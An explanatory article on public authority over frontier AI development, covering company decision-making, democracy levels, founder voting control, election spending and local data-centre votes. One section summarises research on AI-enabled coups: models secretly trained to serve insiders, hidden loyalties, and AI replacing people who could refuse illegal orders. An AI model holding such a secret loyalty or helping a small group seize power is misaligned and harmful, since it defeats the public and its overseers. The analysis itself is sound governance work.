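# Public control of AI development: who should decide what AI companies build, what resources they use and what they release

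## Who decides how AI is built today, and what would public authority change?

Public control of artificial intelligence is the idea that citizens should make some of the decisions that AI companies now make themselves, such as how capable their systems should be, how much electricity and land to use, and which products to release. It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, which cost so much to train that only a handful of companies build them. In the United States these companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on frontier models. Supporters disagree about how the public should exercise control. Some want ordinary legislation, while others want panels of citizens chosen by lottery to make decisions, or want the public to own part of the companies.

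Public authority is the power of citizens, directly or through bodies that answer to them, to make decisions that AI companies must follow. It differs from public input, which means views that a company or government collects from citizens and may ignore.

### The decisions behind a frontier model

A company that wants to train a frontier model first has to secure compute, the chips and computing time needed to train and run it. It often commits to buying compute years ahead. The news outlet The Information estimated Anthropic's compute agreements over the eleven months to August 2026 at up to $517 billion, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?*. Executives negotiate these deals and investors finance them. The deals also narrow later choices, since a company that owes years of payments has a strong reason to keep training and selling.

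A model first learns patterns from a very large body of text, code and other material, and somebody has to choose the sources and filter out what the model should not see. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small group of decision-makers typically devises the rules for these choices on its own.

The raw model will continue almost any text, so the company next trains it to behave as the company wants. In one common method, paid annotators compare pairs of answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. In another, the company writes a list of principles, often called a constitution, and trains the model to follow it. Bachmann and colleagues suspect that in practice a company board often settles what goes into the list. Outsiders may get a chance to comment. In September 2026 Microsoft's AI division published a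 draft code of conduct for its models, including a rule that they must never resist correction or shutdown, and gave the public six weeks to respond. This allows public input, but Microsoft still decides the final text.

Finally, senior people inside the company make the decisions about release. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the safety research group Apollo Research, 2026) lists chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and "Responsible Scaling Officers", who apply a company's own safety policy. Outsiders often cannot learn much more than that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 25% for describing its governance structure, because the company promised that "senior decision-makers are involved" without detailing which bodies decide.

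Companies also decide who gets a model, and the first users are usually their own staff and software. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) doing research and engineering work at any one time, so a model can do a great deal before the public hears of it. Companies also choose which outsiders may test a model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the two firms would not let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, examine their new models.

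Companies also decide when to stop. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a security breach in July 2026 forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic announced temporary changes of pace around the start of September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed them but told Fortune (2026) that the field needs verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

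AI systems may soon make some of these decisions without humans. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while people supervise. Humans still make the important decisions about whether to proceed, but the Apollo researchers expect companies to start delegating these too, because each human step slows down a process that is otherwise automated. If they are right, public authority would have to cover what companies may delegate to AI as well as what they may release.

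Governments have some control over AI development, but it is limited. California and New York laws require frontier developers to produce safety frameworks or transparency reports. In September 2026, leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump in which they promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

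Earlier in 2026, the US government also imposed export controls on one leading AI company, with little justification according to the libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. An official has since said that the government would probably do so again to a company that does not "cooperate". This is arguably public authority, since an elected government gave an order that a company had to follow. But it is a poor example, because without published thresholds or reasons, companies cannot predict such orders and voters cannot judge them.

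### Four things people call "democratic AI"

Company executives and their critics both talk of "democratising AI", but they often mean different things by it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings: democratising the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. Use and development are both matters of access, while governance combines input and authority, which are worth separating. A split into access, profits, input and authority is therefore more useful here.

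Wider access lets more people use an AI system or build on it. A company can provide access by offering a free chatbot or by letting anyone download a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, but neither gives users a say in what the company trains next. Access can even make control harder because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, once a model's weights are public there is no company where a supervisor could be stationed.

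A share of the profits from AI would give people money but would not by itself let them control AI companies. *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, by the campaigning organisation One Project, proposes an "AI dividend" funded by the productivity gains from AI, with citizens deciding how to spend it. A person could benefit every year from a firm whose main product they would vote to ban. One Project therefore treats rules and ownership as separate claims.

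Public input is easy to confuse with public authority over decisions. The Carnegie Council (2024), an ethics institute, describes the democratisation of governance as distributing influence over decisions to a broader community, but "influence" can mean anything from a survey to a veto. It says OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI grants, which funded experiments in consulting the public, reflect this idea. One Project notes that those experiments never became binding. One way to tell input from authority is to check whether the company must accept the public's answer even when it dislikes it.

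### The Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) turns that question into a scale from L0 to L5. The scale was inspired by the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars, which also describe a gradual handover of control. The level depends on which jobs a democratic process does in place of the company or agency that would otherwise decide alone. The paper illustrates the scale with rules on persuasion by AI, but the differences between levels are clearer with a narrower question, such as whether a chatbot may act as a romantic companion to a 16-year-old. Suppose a large chatbot company faces this question and can get help from a panel of citizens, drawn by lottery to resemble the wider population.

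At L0 the company decides alone. Its staff might forbid the practice, allow it with a parent's consent, or allow it freely because teenagers then spend longer on the app. The company can later change its decision without telling anyone.

At L1, citizens inform the decision. The company chooses when to convene a panel, writes the question and interprets the recommendations. If the panel recommends that the chatbot never play a boyfriend or girlfriend to anyone under 18, the company may ban only explicit content for minors, leave the romantic role in place, and still truthfully say that it consulted the public.

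At L2, citizens specify the rule. The panel has to write text the company can apply as it stands, with a definition of romantic role-play, an age limit and an instruction for what the chatbot should do instead. That text takes effect by default, so the company can no longer avoid the rule by doing nothing, as it could at L1. The company can amend or veto the text only through a procedure or criteria it fixed beforehand, such as a recorded board vote with published reasons.

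At L3 the panel's decision binds the company unless a process agreed in advance establishes that the rule is infeasible for technical or legal reasons. This exception would matter a lot in the case of a 16-year-old user, because chatbot companies often do not know how old a user is, and a check strict enough to find out may conflict with privacy law. If the company's own engineers decide what is feasible, L3 begins to resemble L2.

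Even when panel decisions are binding, a company can avoid a difficult subject by never convening a panel on it. L4 addresses this by having the company commit in advance to events that automatically start a binding process. For example, it might promise to convene a new panel whenever it gives the chatbot a more lifelike voice, or whenever it finds from its data that more than a set number of minors are using the chatbot for companionship.

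At L5, citizens also govern the process, through several bodies that check one another. They would decide which events trigger a panel, whether 16-year-olds should sit on it, how someone can appeal, and whether the rules for lonely adults also need review. The company has given up all power over the subject, including the power to redesign the procedure.

A company can be at different levels for different decisions, and a higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving binding power to a badly informed or unrepresentative process binds everyone to a bad decision. They rate Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts on the company's platforms, at L4 for those rulings and L1 for its broader policy advice, but the board was not designed to represent the public. The level measures how much power the company has given up, not who received it or how well they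 use it. At any level, people would have little reason to accept a companion rule from a panel that had heard only the company's experts.

It is debatable which decisions deserve such treatment. Ovadya and colleagues think the case is strongest when a decision burdens third parties, the people affected cannot reasonably opt out, and the stakes justify the expense of the process. They name limits on human-AI relationships as a candidate. The example above only partly fits those criteria, since a teenager can close the app, and a libertarian would leave the matter to the family. Ovadya and colleagues reply that what people choose in the moment can differ a lot from what they would endorse on reflection, and that switching between AI systems is often hard. That reply seems strong for a 16-year-old but weaker for an adult.

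A company that volunteers for L3 can presumably withdraw once a panel costs it money, unless something outside the company binds it. Ovadya and colleagues list this "ability to bind", both legal and technical, among the conditions for the higher levels. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that outside safety evaluators can inspect and warn but have no power to stop anything. They suggest that a contract could give an outsider that power, but that only a law would make the arrangement last.

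### Where in development citizens could decide

The Democracy Levels describe how much power moves but not which decisions it should cover. Bachmann and colleagues address that question using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They go through the stages of developing an AI system and match most of them to a known type of voting problem.

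| Stage | What citizens could settle | How to combine their views |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising a use | Whether to build the system at all, and which test results it must reach | Multi-winner voting to pick the tests, medians to set the thresholds |
| Collecting data | The mix of data types, and which types to exclude | Portioning, which turns votes into shares of a whole |
| Labelling data | How to treat items on which annotators disagree | Voting among annotators, or keeping the spread of answers |
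| Choosing the design and training goals | Trade-offs between capability, energy use and explainability | A vote among workable designs, or a veto on unacceptable ones |
| Fine-tuning | The principles that guide behaviour | Multi-winner voting over candidate principles |
| Deployment | Whether the finished system has met the thresholds | An explicit collective decision |
| Running the system | Which sources it consults and which principles apply | Portioning and vetoes, settled in advance |

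The voting method can affect what a panel decides. Suppose five panel members each name the highest share of test conversations in which a chatbot may slip into romance with an apparent 16-year-old, and they answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2% and 50%. The average is 10.6% and the median, the middle answer, is 1%. If the member who said 50% says 100% instead, the average rises to 20.6% but the median stays at 1%, so that member gains nothing by exaggerating when the panel uses the median. The method also matters in multi-winner voting, where a panel picks several options. If a panel picks ten principles by separate majority votes, a united bloc of 60% can choose all ten, whereas a proportional rule would leave roughly four to the other 40%.

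Bachmann and colleagues also offer a way to check whether a finished system responds to anybody's preferences. They write the system as a function, *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*, where *X* is the user's request, each *P* is what one affected person or group wants, and *Y* is the system's answer. If a company collects the preferences but discards them, the answer depends on *X* alone. The system still passes the standard test of equal treatment, because it ignores everyone's preferences to the same degree. They therefore propose further tests. One compares the answer that takes account of people's preferences with the answer that leaves them out; if people like the second better, the consultation has made things worse. Another counts how often someone would have done better by not taking part.

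These tests could give auditors a number to compare with a company's assurance that it listened to the public. Bachmann and colleagues have proposed them but not yet tried them on a real system. Their formal model also leaves the company out of the set of people with preferences, because the company ultimately decides what *f* looks like. The model can therefore measure the company's responsiveness, but it does not transfer any authority to the public. The same researchers concede that in the earlier stages, developers can easily cite technical requirements as a reason to disregard the public, especially over the design of the model. Citizens are probably in the strongest position at authorisation, which settles what a system is for and how well it must perform before anyone may use it.

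Several kinds of institution could hold this authority. Elected legislatures can pass rules, including bans on manipulative products, and give regulators the power to enforce them. Citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery to mirror the population, can study a question and then recommend or decide. Local voters and councils can approve data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, or impose a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on building them. Governments can buy shares in AI companies, perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), or pay for public AI, meaning systems that public or non-profit bodies run and open to all. These institutions affect different stages of AI development. A vote against a data centre limits computing power but doesn't change how a chatbot behaves, while a shareholding could in principle influence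 every decision in the table if it carries enough votes.

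## How much power do AI companies and their owners hold?

Any of these institutions would take decisions away from the people who make them now. Those people have power because they own chips and shares, and some also spend heavily on elections. Several researchers expect AI to give its owners a kind of power that nobody has yet, and that forecast needs different evidence.

### Compute and capital

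The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It tracked how many chips each company had acquired and converted them to a common unit, the computing power of Nvidia's H100 chip. It missed some chips, and two chips with the same rating can perform differently on real work. These limitations could easily distort the eight-point rise, but they are unlikely to change the finding that five companies own most of the world's AI compute.

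The companies that own compute are not always the ones that train frontier models with it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. No single lab comes close to a monopoly, but Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have relied almost entirely on the big five for their compute. This gives a cloud company power over any lab that rents from it.

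Even direct competitors depend on each other. Anthropic has a contract to pay SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, $1.25 billion a month for compute, and SpaceX bought Anthropic's competitor xAI in February 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The contract comes to $15 billion a year, about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

The largest owners are still building. Amazon expects capital investment of $220 billion in 2026, Google's parent Alphabet about $200 billion and Microsoft $170 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*. Meta forecasts $135 billion to $145 billion. The total of about $730 billion is only a rough guide to AI spending in 2026, because Microsoft's financial year starts in July and some of the money goes to other things, such as warehouses.

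Companies rarely publish what it costs to train a model, but a rough estimate is possible. When Epoch AI compiled its key figures, the largest training run it knew of was for Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, the run would take about 350 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. This leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. Epoch also finds that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so newer models probably cost more even though chips have become cheaper.

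A newcomer might be able to raise $700 million once, but keeping up year after year is much harder. The largest AI data centre that Epoch knew of, which Amazon built for Anthropic, cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. It could repeat Grok 4's training run in about three weeks.

### How a founder controls a company with a minority of its shares

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who can dismiss its chief executive. Usually each share carries one vote, but many technology companies also issue shares with extra votes and reserve them for founders and other insiders.

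Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 100 of them, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 900, with one vote each. The founder owns 10% of the company but casts 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 53%. With these voting rights, a founder who owns a fraction *f* of all shares has a majority when 10*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, which is when *f* is more than one eleventh.

Now suppose this company sells 200 new one-vote shares to pay for data centres. The founder's 1,000 votes become 48% of the new total of 2,100, so the other shareholders can together outvote the founder. To build the data centres and keep control, the founder has to raise the money another way, such as by borrowing or selling shares that carry no votes.

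Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, held 60.6% of the company's votes on 1 October 2026 while owning 13.4% of the company, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. Meta (2026) counted about 1.76 billion one-vote shares and 342 million ten-vote shares at its annual meeting in May. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the ten-vote shares. Even if every one-vote share had been voted against him, he would have won by almost two to one.

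In October, Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, partly to fund its AI spending. A special committee had proposed that Zuckerberg's extra votes expire in certain events, such as his death or departure from the company, but he indicated that he would not support this. He had also told the board that he might leave California because of a proposed tax on billionaires, which could have forced him to sell voting shares. Under the deal that followed, he can sell up to 20% of his new non-voting shares and keep his voting majority (L.A. Times, *How Meta struck a deal to keep Mark Zuckerberg in California*, 2026).

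Musk's position at SpaceX is stronger. After the company lists on the stock market, he would cast 82.4% of the votes while owning about 46% of the shares, based on figures in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in June before the listing. There would be 7.38 billion shares with one vote each and 5.70 billion with ten votes each, for a total of 64.3 billion votes. Musk would hold 0.85 billion of the one-vote shares and 5.22 billion of the ten-vote shares, which together carry 53.0 billion votes. His 46% includes 1.3 billion shares that he can already vote but will keep only if he and the company meet certain conditions.

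Holders of the ten-vote shares also elect 51% of the directors on their own, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. He owns more than 90% of these shares, so the other holders cannot remove him without his vote.

Shareholders who lose a vote can often go to court instead, but SpaceX has restricted this as well. Investors need 3% of the shares to sue on the company's behalf, a stake worth about $53 billion at the planned offer price of $135. Other disputes go to a specialist Texas court or to private arbitration, and investors give up jury trials and cannot bring a class action unless the company agrees. The law professor Ann Lipton said in Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* that SpaceX was "closing off every possible avenue for shareholders to have any influence at all". Musk once wanted less power than this at Tesla, his car company,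 where he said in 2025 that he needed more control, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

Anthropic plans a different arrangement. Under its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, its seven co-founders jointly own one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. A separate trust, whose trustees include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, elects most of the board. No single founder would therefore have as much power as Musk, but public shareholders would have almost none.

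| Company | Who controls most votes | Share of the company | Share of votes | When control ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, June 2026 | Musk | About 46% | 82.4% | No expiry date |
| Meta, October 2026 | Zuckerberg | 13.4% | 60.6% | No expiry date |
| Anthropic, planned | Seven co-founders jointly | About 10% | 50.1% | When fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days |

Large investors have complained about these arrangements. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to Musk and his board, asked SpaceX to give each share one vote, or at least to let the extra votes expire within seven years. The Council represents pension funds and other investors.

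Founders can reasonably defend their extra votes by pointing to investors' returns. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that US technology companies with several classes of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not prove that the extra votes help, because better founders may simply be the ones who can demand them, but it makes it harder to argue that the votes hurt investors.

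The pension funds' proposal solves only part of the problem for the public. One vote per share would move power from Musk to asset managers and other investors, who mostly want SpaceX to make money. A founder with a secure majority could slow down a dangerous project that investors wanted to continue, or speed one up, and nobody outside the company could vote on the decision.

### What AI money did in the 2026 midterms

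AI companies and their executives also tried to influence who would write the rules. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on US elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, took opposite sides on AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First wants stricter rules, and half of the $80 million that its group Public First Action had raised came from Anthropic, which those rules would cover.

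Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won. Public First spent more than $63 million and won 10 of 17 races, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future had a higher win rate, but it backed many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future put about $8 million toward defeating him, and he lost. But Public First had spent $15 million to support him, so it is hard to say that AI money decided the result.

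Individual donors gave far more than the two networks. Musk spent over $445 million, almost four times the networks' combined total. Roughly $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. These donors have many interests besides AI, so their donations can't all be counted as spending on AI policy.

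The results suggest that money could not overcome a strong national swing or guarantee that the winners would side with the groups that backed them. Leading the Future's super PAC spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. But companies can block a new law more easily than they can get one passed. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop them, and a donor can gain access to those senators without changing who wins elections.

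The industry could also spend much more. The two networks' combined $117 million is about what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invest in an hour and a half.

### Could AI let a small group do without everyone else?

AI companies and their owners already exercise power through compute, shares and donations. The more alarming argument is about the power AI might give them later. Rulers and owners have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared a new government. Workers went on strike across Germany, senior officials refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, someone planning a coup might not need people to cooperate.

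*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research group Forethought, describes several ways that AI could help one person or a small group seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, leaving nobody to refuse an illegal order. A few people at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them. If the army and government ministries then adopted that model, it would still serve the people who trained it, and so might later models that it helped to build. Company leaders could also keep their most capable systems to themselves and use huge numbers of copies to plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons.

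Founder control matters here because the second and third routes begin inside a company. A board that can dismiss a chief executive has at least a chance to stop such a plan. There could also be fewer employees to notice the plan as models such as Claude take over more of a company's research.

The most obvious weakness in this argument is that AI cannot drive lorries, repair power lines or guard buildings without capable robots, so strikes would still hurt. But a coup could succeed without replacing every worker, as long as its leaders had enough force to take control and enough people kept working afterwards.

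The plotters also need AI that reliably does what they want. Companies cannot yet guarantee this for their ordinary products, and a secret loyalty that failed at the wrong moment would expose everyone involved. As researchers get better at controlling AI, accidents become less likely, but this obstacle to a plot would weaken and it would matter more whom the systems obey.

A group that wants to overpower everyone else needs a large lead in AI. Several companies now train frontier models, and governments and rivals could use their own systems for defence. Davidson and his co-authors worry that a small lead could grow quickly once AI does most AI research, because the leading company would then improve its systems faster than its rivals. How quickly the lead would grow is disputed.

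AI could also make coups harder. Some soldiers in a human army would obey an illegal order, but a government could require every military AI system to refuse such orders. The Forethought researchers recommend rules like this, along with tests for secret loyalties. Their paper makes a good case that the routes to a coup are possible, but it gives much weaker grounds for judging how likely they are, because nobody has tried them.

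### What limits these companies and their owners today

Competition is probably the strongest limit on AI companies' power now. Customers who dislike one chatbot can often use another, and a lab that loses one supplier of compute can look for a second. But competition mainly limits what one company can do to its rivals and customers, and it does little for a town or a worker affected by all the companies.

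Staff can object, and companies sometimes listen because skilled researchers are hard to replace. After the Bores race, pushback from OpenAI's employees led Brockman to drop a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, although he had already given the same amount earlier in the year. Staff can also protect an executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. In both cases the employees had influence because the company needed them, and according to the forecast, AI could change that.

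Courts have had some effect too. Shareholders sued Meta over its non-voting shares, and in November 2026 the company agreed not to issue them before the end of a trial that starts in April 2027. The agreement delays a $60 billion share sale intended to help fund Meta's AI spending, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. Judging by the closest precedent, the shareholders may win money instead of power. Google settled a similar case in 2013 and later owed the holders of its non-voting shares $522 million, but it still issued the shares.

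Investors who cannot outvote a founder can still sell their shares. Meta's shares fell nearly 8% in a day in July 2026, after it reported a weak sales forecast and almost $700 billion in commitments to future spending (NDTV Profit, *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*). By October, those commitments had reached about $825 billion. Meta had also spent more cash than it brought in for the first time in over a decade, and planned to raise up to $95 billion from investors (Business Standard, *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push*, 2026). The fall in July does not seem to have slowed Zuckerberg down, but his need for outside money still might.

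## Who decides how much land, power, water and computing AI may use?

Much of the money that Meta and its rivals raise goes into data centres. A founder with a majority of shareholder votes can order one, but needs other people's approval to rezone a town's farmland or connect the building to the grid. Many of those people answer to voters, so the public formally has more authority over AI's physical resources than over most other parts of its development.

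### How much data centres use

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, or 1.5% of world demand, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of world demand.

These figures cover all data centres, including those that stream films and process bank payments. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for data centres as a whole. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people keep finding uses that need more energy. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

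A site that draws one gigawatt, or a million kilowatts, for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours (8.76 TWh). An average US home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so the site uses as much electricity as about 830,000 homes. Real sites rarely run at full load, and at 80% the figure would be about 670,000 homes. The growth that the IEA expects by 2030 is equivalent to about 53 such sites at full load.

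Data centres cluster together, so some places feel them far more than the world average suggests.

| Place and year | Data centres (TWh) | All uses (TWh) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 485 | About 32,000 | 1.5% |
| United States, 2023 | 176 | About 4,000 | 4.4% |
| Ireland, 2024 | 7 | About 32 | 22% |
| Virginia, 2023 | 34 | About 132 | 26% |

The US figure comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, the Irish one from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, and the Virginian one from the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund. Britain's 140 proposed data centre schemes might need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. But developers often propose more than they build, so the schemes will probably need much less than that.

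Figures for water are much less reliable, because companies seldom publish them for individual sites. In 2025 the IEA estimated that data centres worldwide use about 560 billion litres a year, including the water used to generate their electricity. People take roughly 7,000 times that amount from rivers, lakes and aquifers. Lawrence Berkeley estimated that US data centres consumed about 66 billion litres on site in 2023, or nearly 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate the one-gigawatt site would need about 9 million litres a day, roughly what 30,000 Americans use at home.

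Heavy water use by a data centre would be a serious problem in a dry county and a minor one beside a large river. How much water a site uses also depends a lot on its cooling design. Many newer sites recirculate water in sealed loops and consume very little, although this can take more electricity. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that most data centres in the state used no more water than a large office building, while a few used far more.

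### Who approves a site

Applied Digital, a Texas company, is building a $3 billion data centre in Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than 1,000 people. In the United States, projects like this generally need a willing landowner and the agreement of the local council, a utility and the utility's regulator. They often also need a state tax break to be financially viable.

A developer first buys the land, or an option to buy it, often through a company whose name doesn't identify the developer. A private sale needs no public hearing. In an opinion column, *Recent election spells slowdown for data center growth*, Karns (2026) reports that Applied Digital persuaded the mayors of Harwood and nearby Fargo to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and that residents heard about the project only three weeks before the groundbreaking.

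Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found such agreements in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities they checked with existing or proposed data centres. Developers have a fair reason for secrecy while they are buying land, since sellers would otherwise raise their prices and rivals would learn their plans. But that reason mostly disappears once a developer holds the land and asks a council for permission, and secrecy then mainly shortens the time residents have to object.

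Next comes zoning, the local rules on what each piece of land is for. A planning board usually holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and then the elected council votes. Harwood's council rezoned 320 acres from agricultural to light industrial use in September 2025 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). A rezoning is usually citizens' best chance to intervene. They can speak at the hearing, vote out the councillors and, in some states, gather signatures for a referendum to overturn the decision. If the land is already zoned industrial, however, the developer may need only a building permit, which officials must issue when the plans meet the code.

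The utility then works out which lines and power stations it would need. If it is a private company, a state commission approves its rates. Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in about ten. Citizens can comment on rate cases, and many states pay a consumer advocate to argue for households. But these cases are long and technical, and a utility's contract with one large customer often stays confidential. The developer may also need state environmental permits to take water or burn gas on the site.

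States also give tax breaks, and this is where citizens have the least say over any one project. A legislature typically exempts data-centre equipment in general, so each qualifying company benefits without a new vote. North Dakota exempts Applied Digital's servers and cooling systems from its 5% sales tax, which saves the company $50 million for every $1 billion of equipment it buys. The state would not necessarily have collected that money, since the company might have built somewhere else. Harwood's mayor expects $1.65 million in taxes from the project by 2028, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026).

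Towns can add tax breaks of their own. In July 2026 the council of Clarksville, Arkansas, authorised up to $55 billion in bonds for a data-centre project (McCauley 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). In arrangements like this, the town usually owns the property on paper and leases it to the developer, which makes agreed payments instead of paying ordinary property tax. Residents collected enough signatures to force a referendum on the financing on 1 December, but they had no direct vote on whether the data centre should be built.

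### What voters have done about it

About 73% of US voters oppose building data centres in their communities, according to a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll reported by The National. Opponents include 55% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). NewsGhana's *Seven In Ten Americans Now Oppose Nearby Data Centers* reports that the climate news outlet Heatmap recorded a rise in opposition from 42% in September 2025 to 71% the following May.

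In an earlier Quinnipiac poll, from March, opponents cited electricity costs (72%), water (64%) and noise (41%). But these voters might accept a project on better terms. In July, 58% would have allowed a data centre that disclosed its electricity use, paid for all its own grid infrastructure and went through public review, while 24% would still have stopped it, according to ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026). Real support would probably be lower, because ARI campaigns for AI regulation and its question assumed that the company would keep its promises.

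By mid-November 2026, voters had decided 47 measures on data centres that year, and 46 of them limited development. On 3 November, they decided 41 measures in ten states and backed limits in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). More than half of the November measures came from citizens' petitions. The group Data Center Resistance estimates that the industry outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The group opposes the industry, but even a much smaller gap would suggest that the industry's spending did little to help it.

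Many data center measures stop short of a total ban. A common one in the Midwest caps a site's power at 25 megawatts, one fortieth of what a one-gigawatt site uses. Others pause approvals for 180 days. One Kansas measure sets a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons (about 380,000 litres) of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

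In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% of voters chose to require voter approval before the city can create a tax district worth more than $10 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). In such a district, the extra property tax from new buildings pays first for the roads and pipes that serve them, and only later for schools and other services.

These votes often come too late to affect projects already under way, because state law may protect a developer that has its approvals. Limits on new sites can even help the owners of existing ones, who then face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

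Harwood was the only place where limits lost in November, by 325 votes to 105. The measure would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings for future large projects, but would not have affected Applied Digital's site. The mayor and the chamber of commerce opposed it. Michael Swartz, who organised the campaign for it, told The Straits Times that he disliked the town's ballot wording so much that "even I would've voted no" (*Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*, 2026). A councilman had also warned that Applied Digital might respond by taking its land, and the tax revenue from it, out of the town, and a threat like this can be enough to make a small town give way.

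Developers have a harder time avoiding restrictions set by higher levels of government. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused new state environmental permits for up to a year while officials study the effects of data centres, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). In Utah, a project backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary had approval for about 40,000 acres beside the shrinking Great Salt Lake. After the state senate's president demanded a 75% cut, O'Leary agreed to roughly halve the project.

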